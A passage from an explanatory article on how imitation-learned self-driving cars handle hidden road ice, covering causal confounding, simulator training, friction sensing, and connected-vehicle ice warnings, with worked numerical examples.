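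Ignoring all past actions would fix this, but the car would also lose the expert's answer and have to ask again on every stretch of road. The car therefore has to record who chose each action. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an action chosen by the learner and the same action chosen by someone else as two different symbols. The car can then treat "fast" as evidence about the road only when the expert chose it.

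## What can practice in simulation add?

In a simulator, a car can drive fast onto ice, hit an obstacle and start again a moment later. Trial-and-error learning needs such resets, which a public road does not allow. An engineer can also start every simulated drive in a skid, so the car can practise rare events often. But the car learns only about the ice that the simulator models, and some driving simulators do not model tyre friction at all.

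### Learning to infer ice from the road's response

Vuorio and colleagues let the imitator explore to learn how icy and dry roads respond to its actions, and in all their experiments it explored in simulation. Their algorithm trains three networks. An *encoder* takes the history of a drive and produces a belief about a code, a short list of numbers that represents the hidden variable. A *road model* predicts the next situation from the current situation, the action and the code. A *policy* chooses an action from the situation and the code. Nothing in the training specifies that the code should represent ice, but a code that separates icy roads from dry ones improves the predictions.

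Training repeats four steps:

1. The simulator draws a value of the hidden variable, and the imitator drives without access to it.
2. The training program adjusts the encoder and the road model so that they better predict what happened next on that drive.
3. The encoder reads the expert's recorded drives and attaches a code to each.
4. Behavioural cloning trains the policy to predict the expert's action from the situation and the code.

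In step 2, the program maximises the average of

$$\ln p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, z) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid h_t)\,\|\,q(z \mid h_{t-1})\big),$$

where $z$ is a code drawn from the encoder's belief $q$. The first term is high when the code helps to predict the road's response. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the belief has moved since the previous step, so the second term discourages changes of belief that don't improve the predictions. The weight $\beta$ was 0.001 in the bandit experiment.

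The formula has no term for the probability of the action because the imitator could not observe the ice when it chose its actions, so the encoder learns the interventional formula. If the expert had driven in step 1, the encoder would have learned to infer whether the road was icy from the expert's speed.

The imitator explores with its own current policy, which avoids training a second one and concentrates the data on situations the imitator will meet later. After training, the car should in theory draw a code at random from its belief at each step. In the experiments it used the average code instead, which made little difference.

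Step 3 is the weak point on an icy road. The encoder assigns a code to a recorded drive based only on the road's response, and there is hardly any response when an expert drives slowly on ice. In the example, about 120 of the 200 icy drives contain no fast stretch. If driving slowly reveals nothing about ice, all 120 get a code that means "no evidence either way". Almost every drive with that code is a slow one on ice, so the policy learns to drive slowly whenever it has no evidence. The car has no evidence at the start of any drive, so it would set off slowly, learn nothing about the road and stay slow the whole way, even on a dry road. Recordings that include some hard braking at low speed would avoid this, because they would give the encoder evidence of how slippery the road is.

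In their control tasks, Vuorio and colleagues found it better to train the policy on the code inferred at each moment of the expert's drive than on the code inferred by the end. The policy then trains with only as much evidence as it will have when it drives. In the icy-road example, training this way could bring back some of the delusion. Suppose again that a wheel slips on half of fast icy stretches and a tenth of fast dry ones. Of the expert's 1,000 drives, 81 begin with a fast stretch and a slip, and 76 of those are on dry roads, because the expert rarely drives fast on ice. A policy that learned from these drives would drive fast again after a slip 89% of the time, while the interventional figure is 45%.

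### How well it worked

Vuorio and colleagues compared their method with naive cloning (behavioural cloning with a memory) and with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make the expert's behaviour the best choice, then trains the imitator by trial and error to earn it. GAIL trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the expert's. The imitator earns more reward when the discriminator is less able to distinguish the two.

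In principle, this should correct the delusion, because the discriminator scores the imitator's own driving. In the example, about 0.7% of the expert's drives begin with two fast stretches and a slip on each, compared with about 4% of the deluded car's. A discriminator given whole drives could learn to penalise the difference.

On the five-armed bandit, the new method closely matched the interventional formula on both the expert's games and its own. It needed the exploration data and more training than cloning did. GAIL did not recover the interventional policy. There is always a deterministic policy that maximises GAIL's reward, but the expert in this game is random and pulls the best arm only 60% of the time.

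On the three simulated control tasks, the new method clearly beat naive cloning. It matched DAgger on two tasks and came close on the third, without asking the expert anything. GAIL beat naive cloning but not the new method on the spacecraft task (LunarLander). On the running animal (HalfCheetah) and four-legged body (Ant) tasks, GAIL did worse than naive cloning, even though it received four times as much data per training step as the other methods. Vuorio and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning can solve the problem in theory when the expert is deterministic, but is difficult to get working.

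These results are encouraging about the delusion, but the tasks were easier than driving on ice. The method had unlimited expert data, and Vuorio and colleagues did not try to limit how much practice it needed. The hidden variable also stayed fixed within each attempt, whereas ice is patchy. If a car's calculations assumed a fixed road condition, ten fast stretches without a slip would put the probability of ice at 0.07%. If the road then froze, it would take five slips in a row to raise that probability above 50%. If an engineer instead built in a 1% chance that each dry stretch gives way to ice, three slips would be enough, but the car could still meet an obstacle before the third.

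### Invented mistakes

Engineers can also invent examples of the mistakes that are missing from the expert's drives. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a network on about 30 million examples of real driving, or about 60 days at the wheel. Its input was an overhead map with other road users drawn as boxes, rather than raw camera images, and its output was a path for the car's controller to follow. They found that cloning was not enough even with this much data, because the car would hit a vehicle parked on a narrow street or get stuck behind it.

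The view from above made it easy to invent mistakes. The training program took a recorded path, shifted the car at the midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis and turned it by up to 60 degrees. It then fitted a smooth path through the new position that rejoined the expert's. Some invented paths hit other vehicles or left the road. To teach the network to avoid this, Bansal and colleagues added losses that grew with the overlap between the car's predicted position and other objects or the area off the road. They gave each invented example a tenth of the weight of a real one. In the full version, training also ignored the imitation losses on a random half of the examples, leaving only the added losses.

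In the test, five versions of the network each drove 20 variations of three situations in *closed loop*, meaning that the network's own actions determined what it encountered next.

| Version | Passes a parked car | Hits it | Gets stuck behind it | Recovers after being displaced | Slows for a slow car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 75% |
| With invented mistakes | 55% | 45% | 0% | 50% | 95% |
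| With added losses too | 40% | 60% | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| With less weight on imitation | 55% | 45% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Full version | 90% | 10% | 0% | 100% | 85% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the full version was clearly better than cloning at passing a parked car and at recovering. It did less well behind a slow car because it sometimes tried too hard to pass. It also drove a real car and behaved as it had in simulation.

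On recorded drives, the plain clone predicted the expert's path more accurately than the full version did, but it drove worse. As with the delusion, only a closed-loop test revealed this.

The method relies on a collision being easy to recognise from geometry, but ice changes whether the tyres can follow a path. If we treat the car as a point and let all its grip go into steering, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs at least 10 m on the example's dry road, and at least 29 m on ice, to move half a metre sideways and straighten up. An invented correction that works on a dry road may therefore be impossible on ice, and the model cannot learn the difference from a loss that measures only overlap.

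### A penalty for crashing

A reward can cover more than a list of invented mistakes, because it scores whatever the car does. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) describes *BC-SAC*, a method from Waymo that combines behavioural cloning with a reinforcement learning algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC). BC-SAC trains a policy on a weighted mixture of two aims, predicting the human driver's action and earning reward in simulation. The reward only penalises coming too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road, because the policy learns the rest of good driving by imitation. The policy mainly copies the drivers in situations that the recordings cover well, and relies mainly on the reward elsewhere.

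The data came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate classifier rated how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss if Waymo's planning software drove it again in simulation. All the methods did best when they trained on the 10% of segments rated riskiest, and the table shows those results. A failure is a collision or leaving the road, and progress is the distance covered along the route as a share of the human driver's. MGAIL is a variant of GAIL that also uses the simulator's equations of motion.

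| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC (reward only) | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

*Imitation Is Not Enough* reports that BC-SAC had over 38% fewer safety events than MGAIL on the hardest 1% of segments. Over all segments, BC-SAC did slightly worse than MGAIL and covered less of the route. The reward helped most where human examples were scarce, which is also where one would want help when learning to drive on ice.

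Some of the remaining failures came from the simulator, where other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. In 15 of the 40 BC-SAC failures that the researchers examined, another road user ran into the car when it was no longer where the human driver had been.

The simulator also left out the loss of grip that makes ice dangerous. It calculated the car's next position from its steering and acceleration with a *kinematic bicycle model*, which has no tyre forces, so the car always braked as hard as the policy commanded. A policy trained there could be penalised for collisions but could not learn that stopping takes longer on ice.

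### When the car sees less than the driver

The BC-SAC paper did not examine how much of the benefit came from differences between what people and cars perceive. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this question. Its starting example is a car that must drive in fog after learning from drives recorded in clear weather. The car's best option is to slow down and react quickly to whatever appears, but the recorded drivers never had to drive that way. A car without a forecast is in a similar position on a road that may be icy, because its best action may be one that a driver who knew whether there was ice would rarely take.

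An experiment in a 13-by-13 maze demonstrates the problem. The expert always knows where the goal is and heads straight for it. The imitator sees only a small area around itself, so it has to search for the goal, which the expert never does. An imitator given the expert's view soon learned by cloning to reach the goal as quickly as possible. With the restricted view, the imitator could not learn to search from the expert, and it did much worse than an agent trained by reinforcement learning with the same view.

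For driving, they used Waymax, a simulator based on recordings from six American cities, and trained on about 153,000 scenarios lasting nine seconds each. They restricted the car's perception in five ways. In three versions, the car could see only within a circle of 4 m or 6 m, or within a 4 m cone. In another, its own position had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 m. In the fifth, each vehicle disappeared from view 70% of the time. They then compared cloning with a policy trained on the combined loss

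$$L = L_{\text{cloning}} + 0.05\, L_{\text{reward}},$$

where the reward subtracts 1 for every moment in which the car overlaps another vehicle and 1 for every moment off the road.

| Perception | Scenarios with a collision, cloning | With the penalty added | Scenarios off the road, cloning | With the penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Position error | 22.3% | 20.9% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
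| Vehicles hidden at random | 23.0% | 21.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| 6 m circle | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| 4 m circle | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| 4 m cone | 25.2% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

The penalty helped only a little, and the car still collided in more than a fifth of scenarios. Grislain and colleagues attribute the improvement to the gap between human and machine perception. The table supports this only weakly, because the collision rate fell about as much with unrestricted perception as with restricted perception. They point out, however, that even the unrestricted car lacks some of what a human perceives, such as sounds. The best evidence for their explanation is the result with the 4 m cone, where the share of moments spent in collision fell from 5.7% to 3.7% while the policy moved further from the human drivers' behaviour. The car had apparently learned something useful that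 nobody had demonstrated, and Grislain and colleagues saw penalty-trained cars brake hard when something came into view.

Driving on an icy road calls for this kind of learning, but Waymax cannot provide it because an action in this version of the simulator is a displacement, and the car appears at the new position. It could go from 20 m/s to a standstill from one moment to the next.

### Simulated snow and simulated grip

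Newer simulators produce much more realistic winter scenes. Waymo (2026) has announced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's system for generating interactive three-dimensional worlds. Waymo's model produces both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers can add snow with a text prompt, and Waymo's examples include the Golden Gate Bridge under light snow and a snow-covered street with palm trees. They can also replay a recorded drive with different actions to see what would have happened. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), Waymo uses these worlds to train its cars on unusual situations.

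Practice of this kind should help a car cope with snow it can see. Black ice may look the same as an ordinary road, so the simulation needs to reproduce how a car moves when it brakes on ice. Waymo's announcement describes what the sensors would record but not how the tyres would grip.

A simulator trained on recordings can also reproduce the delusion. In the expert's drives, only 1.3% of fast stretches are icy. A simulator trained on those drives, with no record of which roads were icy, would make a wheel slip on 10.5% of fast stretches, as in the recordings. On real roads, a car that chose its speed without the forecast would slip on 18%. The error is much larger for crashes. If an obstacle appears on a fast stretch, the car would crash 1.3% of the time in the simulator and 20% of the time on the road. Practising in the simulator would therefore teach the car that driving fast is safer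 than it is.

Vuorio and colleagues cite Rezende and colleagues (2020), who found the same problem in learned models that use only part of the state. The engineers can avoid it by setting the road condition separately from the car's speed, which they can do in a simulator with explicit tyre physics. Waymo's announcement does not make clear whether its simulator has this problem.

A simulator's explicit physics must also be accurate. Suppose engineers give simulated ice a friction coefficient of 0.2, which would suit a treated road, while the real value is 0.1. A car trained in the simulator to drive as fast as is safe on ice would learn to drive at about 11.6 m/s, the highest speed from which it could stop for an obstacle 40 m ahead. On the real road, it would hit the obstacle at about 8 m/s. More practice in the simulator would not reveal the mistake, because the car would pass every test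 there.

Errors in how the simulator produces slips would also affect the car's belief about ice. Suppose a wheel slips on half of fast icy stretches in the simulator but on only a fifth in reality, and on a tenth of fast dry stretches in both. If the car starts with a 20% probability of ice, then after five fast stretches without a slip it would lower that to 1.3%, when the correct figure is about 12%. Vuorio and colleagues' encoder would have the further difficulty of learning from simulated responses but having to interpret an expert's drives on real roads.

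### Training on many friction values

Since nobody knows the exact friction of the next road, engineers often vary it in training. This is called *domain randomisation*. Before each simulated drive, the program draws a friction coefficient $\mu$ from a chosen distribution $p(\mu)$ and looks for the policy with the highest average reward,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim p(\mu)}\big[R(\pi, \mu)\big],$$

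where $R(\pi,\mu)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on a road with that friction. A policy that sees only the present moment has to find one compromise for all roads. A policy with a memory can work out the friction from how the car responds and adapt. It avoids the causal delusion because it chose its own actions in training.

When engineers choose a distribution of friction for the simulator, they are making an assumption about how slippery real roads are. If they draw friction evenly between 0.1 and 0.8, the fast car will be unable to stop within 40 m on 83% of simulated roads, compared with 20% in the example, so the policy would learn to be much more cautious than the real roads require. If they leave out ice, the policy will not learn how to handle it. *Smooth Model Predictive Path Integral Control without Smoothing* (2021) trained a network to predict a simulated car's motion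 from its recent states and actions. The training data came from human driving on surfaces with friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.0, and the network also predicted well at values not in that data. This is good evidence that a network can infer friction from a short history, but not that it can do so on ice with a coefficient of 0.1.

An earlier paper, *High-speed Autonomous Drifting with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), describes a controller for drifting, in which a car deliberately slides round corners. In simulation, the controller handled unfamiliar combinations of tyre friction and vehicle mass, and even different friction on the front and rear wheels. However, the friction settings ran from 2.6 to 4.4, on a scale that clearly differs from that of real roads.

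*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) compared several amounts of variation over 20 laps each. With more variation in friction, the cars lapped more slowly but strayed less from the track. Too much variation in friction, mass and weight distribution together could make the car drive worse overall. The variation in friction represented small changes in temperature and dust, so these results are weak evidence about a drop in friction from 0.8 to 0.1.

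*SceneFactory* (2026) is closer to the problem of ice. It trained one policy in a simulator where 10% of the worlds had wet roads, and gave it the surface type as an input. It trained another only on dry asphalt. The wet-road policy seems to have learned to brake more gently when grip was low, but on short routes it was no more successful than the other. In simulated heavy rain, both policies succeeded only about 8% of the time. The friction coefficient there was about 0.001, a hundredth of the example's value for ice and so low that hardly any policy could have steered or braked. The paper recommends training with more wet roads and testing at intermediate levels of water. Those levels are more relevant to ice, because a careful driver can still stop on it.

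### From the simulator to a real car

The hardest question is whether skills learned on simulated roads carry over to real ones. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the transfer "inherently arduous", especially when the car relies only on its own sensors, without a map. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive*, mention an earlier drifting controller that performed well in simulation but could not complete its manoeuvres on a physical car.

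Zhou and colleagues overcame this on a one-tenth-scale car weighing under 5 kg, with a motor for each wheel. Their simulator uses a fairly simple model of the car and tyres but runs a million cars at once, about 300,000 times faster than real time, so an hour of computing provides about 34 years of driving. They randomised the tyre parameters, paths, starting conditions and outside disturbances. Without further training, the resulting policy drifted the physical car along complicated paths, including one based on the Olympic rings. This suggests that varied training conditions can make up for some lack of realism in the simulator. But the car relied on a motion-capture system to track its position, which a car on a public road does not have.

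*Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges* (2025), another small-scale test, trained lane-keeping controllers in simulation, then adjusted them with a limited number of real drives. Artificial snow, reflections and missing lane markings on the physical test track made it harder for the car to detect its path, which is a different winter problem from invisible ice.

Full-size cars have also run learned controllers. *Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning* (2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning controlled a real Toyota GR Supra. The most relevant test for icy roads is in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026). Reachability analysis finds the positions and speeds from which a car can still avoid a collision. The researchers had a trained policy steer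 a production passenger car around an obstacle on a slippery surface, starting at about 15 m/s with electronic stability control switched off. The car avoided the obstacle and kept a larger safety margin than it did with the comparison method.

Steering is a sensible skill to practise for ice. At 15 m/s on the example's ice, a car needs about 115 m to brake to a stop, but it could in principle move two metres sideways and straighten up within 43 m. The test shows that a learned policy can use the little grip there is on a real road, but not how a car would respond to an unexpected patch of ice, because the researchers made the surface as uniform as they could.

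Skilful steering could not keep the fast car in the icy-road example from hitting the obstacle either. After the reaction time, the car has 30 m left and covers them in 1.5 seconds. Even if all its grip went into steering, it would move only about 1.1 m sideways in that time, less than the width of a car.

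## What can sensors, forecasts and other vehicles tell the car?

The fast car hits the obstacle because it detects the ice only when it brakes. The most direct remedy is to measure the road's grip, or get the forecast, before the car speeds up.

### Why gentle driving reveals little

When a car brakes, its tyres turn slightly more slowly than the car moves, which stretches the rubber touching the road. Engineers call the relative difference in speed *slip*. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, defines it as

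$$\kappa = \frac{R\omega - v}{|v|},$$

where $R$ is the tyre's radius, $\omega$ its rate of rotation and $v$ the speed of the wheel's centre. Slip is negative during braking, so the figures below leave out the minus sign. A car can estimate its slip from wheel sensors and satellite positioning, and its braking force from how quickly it slows down.

As slip increases, the tyre force rises to a peak, which sets the friction coefficient, and then falls somewhat as the tyre begins to slide. *Roadway Friction Screening and Measurement with Automated Vehicle Telematics and Control* (Li, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that slip mostly stays below 0.05 in everyday driving. That is usually too little to reach the peak, so methods that use data only from ordinary driving often give only a lower limit on friction.

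Well below the peak, slip depends mostly on the stiffness of the tyre, not on the road. The brush model, a simple textbook model that treats the tread as a row of elastic bristles, shows why. It gives the braking force as a share of the weight:

$$f = \mu\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{C\kappa}{3\mu}\right)^3\right] \quad \text{for } \kappa \le \frac{3\mu}{C},$$

where $C$ is the tyre's stiffness. For very small slip this is close to $C\kappa$, and the friction coefficient $\mu$ drops out. The table uses $C = 20$ on both surfaces, an illustrative value.

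| Braking force, share of weight | Slip on dry road | Slip on ice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| 0.05 | 0.26% | 0.31% |
| 0.09 | 0.47% | 0.80% |
| 0.15 | 0.80% | Beyond the tyre's grip |

Under light braking, with a force of 0.05 of the car's weight, wheel speed at 8 m/s differs by about 4 mm/s between the two surfaces. Ojala simulated wheel sensors with a typical random error of about 16 mm/s and satellite speed readings with a typical random error of 100 mm/s, so a single reading could not reveal the difference.

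Some researchers have tried to infer friction from the slope of the curve at low slip. Ojala considers this unreliable, because the estimates are noisy and the slope does not always correlate with friction. Extrapolating the curve is also risky, because it can overestimate the peak, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. In a simulation in *Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data* (2025), a tyre model fitted to slip of up to 2% greatly overestimated the peak, while one fitted to slip of up to 8% captured it.

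### A brake pulse at low speed

The car could instead brake briefly on purpose. Suppose it is travelling at 8 m/s on a clear stretch and applies the brakes for 0.3 seconds, hard enough to produce a force of 0.3 times its weight on a dry road. If the road is dry, the car slows by about 0.9 m/s. On ice the tyres can produce only a third of that force, so the car slows by at most 0.3 m/s and the anti-lock system releases the brakes to keep the wheels turning. The difference in deceleration is about 2 m/s², ten times the random error that Ojala assumed for an accelerometer reading. The test takes less than 2.5 m of road.

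If the road can only be dry or icy, as in the example, one pulse is enough to tell which it is. Real friction takes many values, and a successful pulse shows only that it is at least 0.3. That is enough for the car to drive at up to 13.9 m/s and still stop within 40 m. To show that 20 m/s is safe, the pulse would have to brake the car with a force of 0.68 times its weight, which is close to an emergency stop.

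The pulse also tests only the road under the tyres. Albinsson (2018), in *Online and Offline Identification of Tyre Model Parameters*, points out that the surface may change within a short distance, which limits the time available for an estimate. He investigated deliberate tests of this kind and found them feasible. Their advantage is that a driver or an on-board system can request an estimate when needed.

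A car can test the road's grip without slowing down by driving one pair of wheels while braking the other. However, *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024) warns that these opposing torques leave the tyre forces unbalanced at high slip. It also criticises earlier work for not considering when a test should begin, an omission that could make the test unsafe on a real road.

Li and colleagues propose using automated vehicles with no passengers, which can brake and accelerate sharply without upsetting anyone. Their controller permits a test only if, even if the vehicle in front braked as hard as it could at any moment, the car would avoid a collision and the vehicle behind would not have to brake too hard. In simulation, this worked for a car that started 10 m behind another at 10 m/s. Repeated tests with a real automated car also gave consistent estimates, but they were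 done on dry concrete, where a skid was much less likely than on ice.

### Detecting ice without braking

Even when a car is just cruising, its signals may contain faint signs of a slippery road. *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (Hariharan, Basiri and Singh, 2026) looked for them in about 10 hours of driving on snow and ice and 20 hours on dry or damp roads. An optical sensor labelled the surface, and the researchers trained two models to predict the label from ordinary signals such as wheel speeds and acceleration. The model that was better at detecting slippery roads used four seconds of data at a time and recognised 92% of the snow and ice samples and 98% of the dry ones.

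These figures are probably optimistic. A new four-second sample began every 0.1 seconds, so neighbouring samples were nearly identical, and the researchers split them at random between training and testing. They acknowledge that this may have leaked information into the test. They inspected the results on drives left out of training but did not calculate error rates for them. They also left out wet roads and grouped snow with ice, so the 92% doesn't show how well the method detects black ice.

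The output takes about three seconds to settle after the road surface changes, because the system smooths its last 30 results. At 20 m/s, a car covers 60 m in that time, more than the 40 m it can see.

Cameras can show the road further ahead. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) combines images from New York State's roadside cameras with weather forecasts, and reports that many earlier image-based methods had accuracies of 87% to 96%. Those studies used different data and categories, and none of these percentages measures how often thin transparent ice is misclassified. If 20% of road stretches are icy, a detector with 96% overall accuracy could still miss a fifth of the icy ones, and one with 87% accuracy could miss almost two thirds.

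Infrared sensors are more likely to detect clear ice, because water and ice absorb some infrared wavelengths differently even when both look transparent. For labelling, Hariharan and colleagues used an optical sensor that distinguished dry, moist, wet, snowy and icy surfaces. They treated its labels as correct, so they did not measure how often it was wrong.

A thermometer is cheaper, and a warm reading can nearly rule ice out. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) discarded apparent icing events from its weather-station data as physically implausible if the road surface was above 5 °C. A cold reading is much weaker evidence for ice than a warm one is against it. If all the icy stretches in the example were below freezing, along with a quarter of the dry ones (an invented figure), a sub-zero reading would raise the belief in ice only from 0.20 to 0.50.

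### How much to trust a warning

Suppose the car has an ice detector with the error rates that Hariharan and colleagues measured for snow and ice. It gives a warning on 92% of icy stretches and 2% of dry ones. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a warning is

$$P(\text{ice} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.92}{0.2 \times 0.92 + 0.8 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.184}{0.200} = 0.92.$$

Without a warning, the probability of ice is $0.016/0.800 = 0.02$. If the car again mixes the expert's icy-road and dry-road driving in proportion to these probabilities, it drives fast 12% of the time after a warning and 93% of the time without one.

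| Over 1,000 stretches | Fast on ice | Slow on dry road |
|---|---|---|
| Car without a detector | 154 | 184 |
| Car with the detector | 37 | 67 |
| Expert | 10 | 40 |

The detector removes most of the gap between the car and the expert, but the result depends heavily on how common ice is. Hariharan and colleagues report that 97.9% of their model's slippery-road predictions were correct. These error rates would give that figure if slippery and dry samples were equally common. If only one stretch of road in 100 were icy, two out of three warnings would be false.

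It also depends on the kind of ice. If the detector noticed only half of the icy stretches because the rest had thin, clear ice, but the designers still assumed it noticed 92%, the car would drive fast on about 105 of the 200 icy stretches. When no warning came, the car would lower its belief that the road was icy to 0.02, when it should lower it only to 0.11.

A car must not count the same evidence more than once. Consecutive four-second samples share 97.5% of their data, so an error in one is likely to recur in the next. If the car treated ten samples without a warning as independent observations, it would become practically certain after one second that the road was dry.

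An imperfect warning does not remove the causal delusion either. Suppose the detector gives one warning at the start of a drive and the car drives the first stretch fast anyway, which it has a 12% chance of doing. An interventional car's belief in ice stays at 0.92, apart from any evidence from the tyres. A clone with a memory treats its own speed as evidence that the warning was false, so its belief drops to 0.38 and it drives the next stretch fast with probability 0.61.

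### Forecasts and other vehicles

The simplest way to give the car the expert's information is to send it the forecast, which requires no new sensor. But a forecast covers a wide area and may miss a single frozen bridge. Road weather stations measure conditions directly, but only at their own locations. Other vehicles can provide information about some of the places that forecasts and stations miss.

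Volvo Cars' *Volvo models across Europe to warn each other of slippery roads* describes Slippery Road Alert, a commercial system that collects road-surface information from cars further ahead and warns approaching drivers. It began in Sweden and Norway in 2016 and later became available across Europe.

*Connected safety*, a page in Volvo's manual, states that the feature works only if both cars have an internet connection, both owners have switched it on, and the road is in Volvo's database. It adds that a driver may still get no warning on a slippery road, because gentle steering, braking and acceleration rarely reveal that the road is slippery. Neither document gives a rate of missed or false warnings.

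The lack of a warning is only weak evidence that the road is free of ice. Suppose each connected car that crosses an icy stretch has a 5% chance of braking hard enough to reveal the ice, and there are no false alarms. After ten cars pass without a warning, the estimated probability of ice falls only from 0.20 to 0.13. If no car has passed, it should stay at 0.20. The car therefore needs a count of the connected cars that have passed, as well as any warnings they sent. Drivers who have heard the forecast also tend to brake gently, which makes a warning less likely on mornings when ice is expected.

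The speed of other traffic could also help. If a human who knows the forecast is driving the car in front, its slow speed is evidence of ice. The speeds of a fleet of clones without the forecast would not be, and if each clone treated the others' speeds as expert decisions, they could reinforce one another's mistakes.

Sweden has gone furthest in pooling road friction data from different manufacturers. Höglund and Engstedt wrote in *Digital Winter. Connected vehicles for safer roads* (2019) that carmakers rarely shared such data with road authorities. The Swedish Transport Administration now buys it from Volvo and Volkswagen, according to Luleå University of Technology's *New research enables private cars to inform the Swedish Transport Administration* (2026). The cars produce an average of 43 million friction observations a month. Sofia Sollén, whose doctoral research made the scheme possible,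 says readings are highly reliable when they come from braking hard enough to trigger the anti-lock system. She says other systems can detect slippery roads earlier and over a wider area, but with more uncertainty.

The European Transport Safety Council reports in *Sweden uses real-time car data to detect slippy roads* (2025) that the car data costs 7 million kronor (about €635,000) a year. It provides 300 million measurement points, compared with 3,000 from the test vehicles used before, and the authority combines them with readings from 750 weather stations. But in the first winter the authority mainly used the data to check how well its anti-icing work had gone. Luleå University of Technology describes real-time use as a future possibility, so the scheme does not yet show that a car can rely on such data to choose its speed.

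*Real User Friction for Winter Maintenance Operation and Evaluation*, an American research project record, describes friction estimates for 75-foot (23 m) segments of road, aggregated every ten minutes. Segments that short can pick out a frozen bridge, but the bridge could freeze between updates. *Using Connected Vehicle Data to Enhance Winter Safety* (2024), a summary from Iowa's transport department, concludes that friction data may not be cost-effective where too few connected vehicles drive. The project's lead investigator worked for NIRA Dynamics, the Volkswagen subsidiary that supplied the data, which makes this caution more credible but means independent researchers should check any favourable findings.

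Even an accurate reading from another car may not apply to the car receiving it. *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* (2023) notes that friction varies with vehicle type, tyre type and tyre wear. Li and colleagues therefore estimate a correction for each vehicle, then average the corrected readings, giving more weight to the precise ones.

Averaging assumes that friction is the same across the whole segment, which is false when ice is patchy. If five cars brake on dry parts of a segment and measure 0.8, while a sixth brakes on ice and measures 0.1, the plain average is 0.683. That is just above the 0.68 the example car needs to drive fast. *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* avoids this problem by estimating the lowest friction among the patches in each segment, which is safer for choosing a speed.

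### Teaching an old recording about a new sensor

A cloned policy cannot learn to slow down when an ice sensor detects ice if its training recordings lack the sensor's readings. To add information about ice, the engineers can record new drives with the sensor fitted, or look up the weather records for the time and place of each old drive.

The best record to match with a demonstration is the forecast the expert would have heard that morning. A later measurement may show ice on a stretch where the forecast missed it and the expert drove fast. Matching demonstrations with measurements can still work, but the car will then also need measurements while driving, and it will copy the expert's mistakes as well as their caution.

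Records can also be wrong. In *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift*, Etesami and Geiger (2020) study what happens when the demonstrator, the people recording the demonstrations and the imitator all have different sensors. In one example, similar to Zhang and colleagues' tail-light problem, the recordings omit the indicator light of the car in front, so a naive imitator speeds up and slows down at random and sometimes crashes. They show that engineers can sometimes recover the demonstrator's behaviour from incomplete recordings if they know how the recording sensors err.

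On the icy road, let $y$ be what the weather record shows and $\theta$ the true condition. The recordings reveal how often each action $a$ occurs with each record, and these frequencies satisfy

$$P(a, y) = \sum_\theta P(y \mid \theta)\, P(a, \theta).$$

In an invented example, the records mark 80% of icy stretches and 10% of dry ones as icy. The expert then appears to drive fast on 35% of the stretches marked icy, because a third of them were dry. A clone that learned from these labels and later received an accurate ice sensor would drive fast on 35% of icy stretches, seven times as often as the expert.

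The equation corrects this. Let $x$ be the share of all stretches that are icy and driven fast, and $z$ the share that are dry and driven fast. The recordings give

$$0.8x + 0.1z = 0.084, \qquad 0.2x + 0.9z = 0.686.$$

The solution is $x = 0.01$ and $z = 0.76$. The records also mark 24% of all stretches as icy, which is possible only if 20% are actually icy. Dividing $x$ by 0.2 and $z$ by 0.8 gives the expert's true rates, 5% on ice and 95% on dry road.

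This works only if the errors in the records are unrelated to the expert's speed once we know the true condition, which would not hold if the same faulty forecast had affected both the driver's speed and the record. The records must also distinguish icy roads from dry ones to some extent. Without any record of ice, single stretches give only one equation, $x + z = 0.77$, which is consistent with an expert who drives fast on every icy stretch or on none. Etesami and Geiger had this problem in a simulated driving test where the recordings left out the indicator light, and had to add an assumption about how drivers respond to it.

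Whether a drive is labelled icy also depends on how the records define ice. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* counts an icing event only if it includes at least ten minutes of ice readings, to exclude brief sensor errors. That is sensible for studying the weather, but a drive over ice that lasted eight minutes would be wrongly labelled ice-free.

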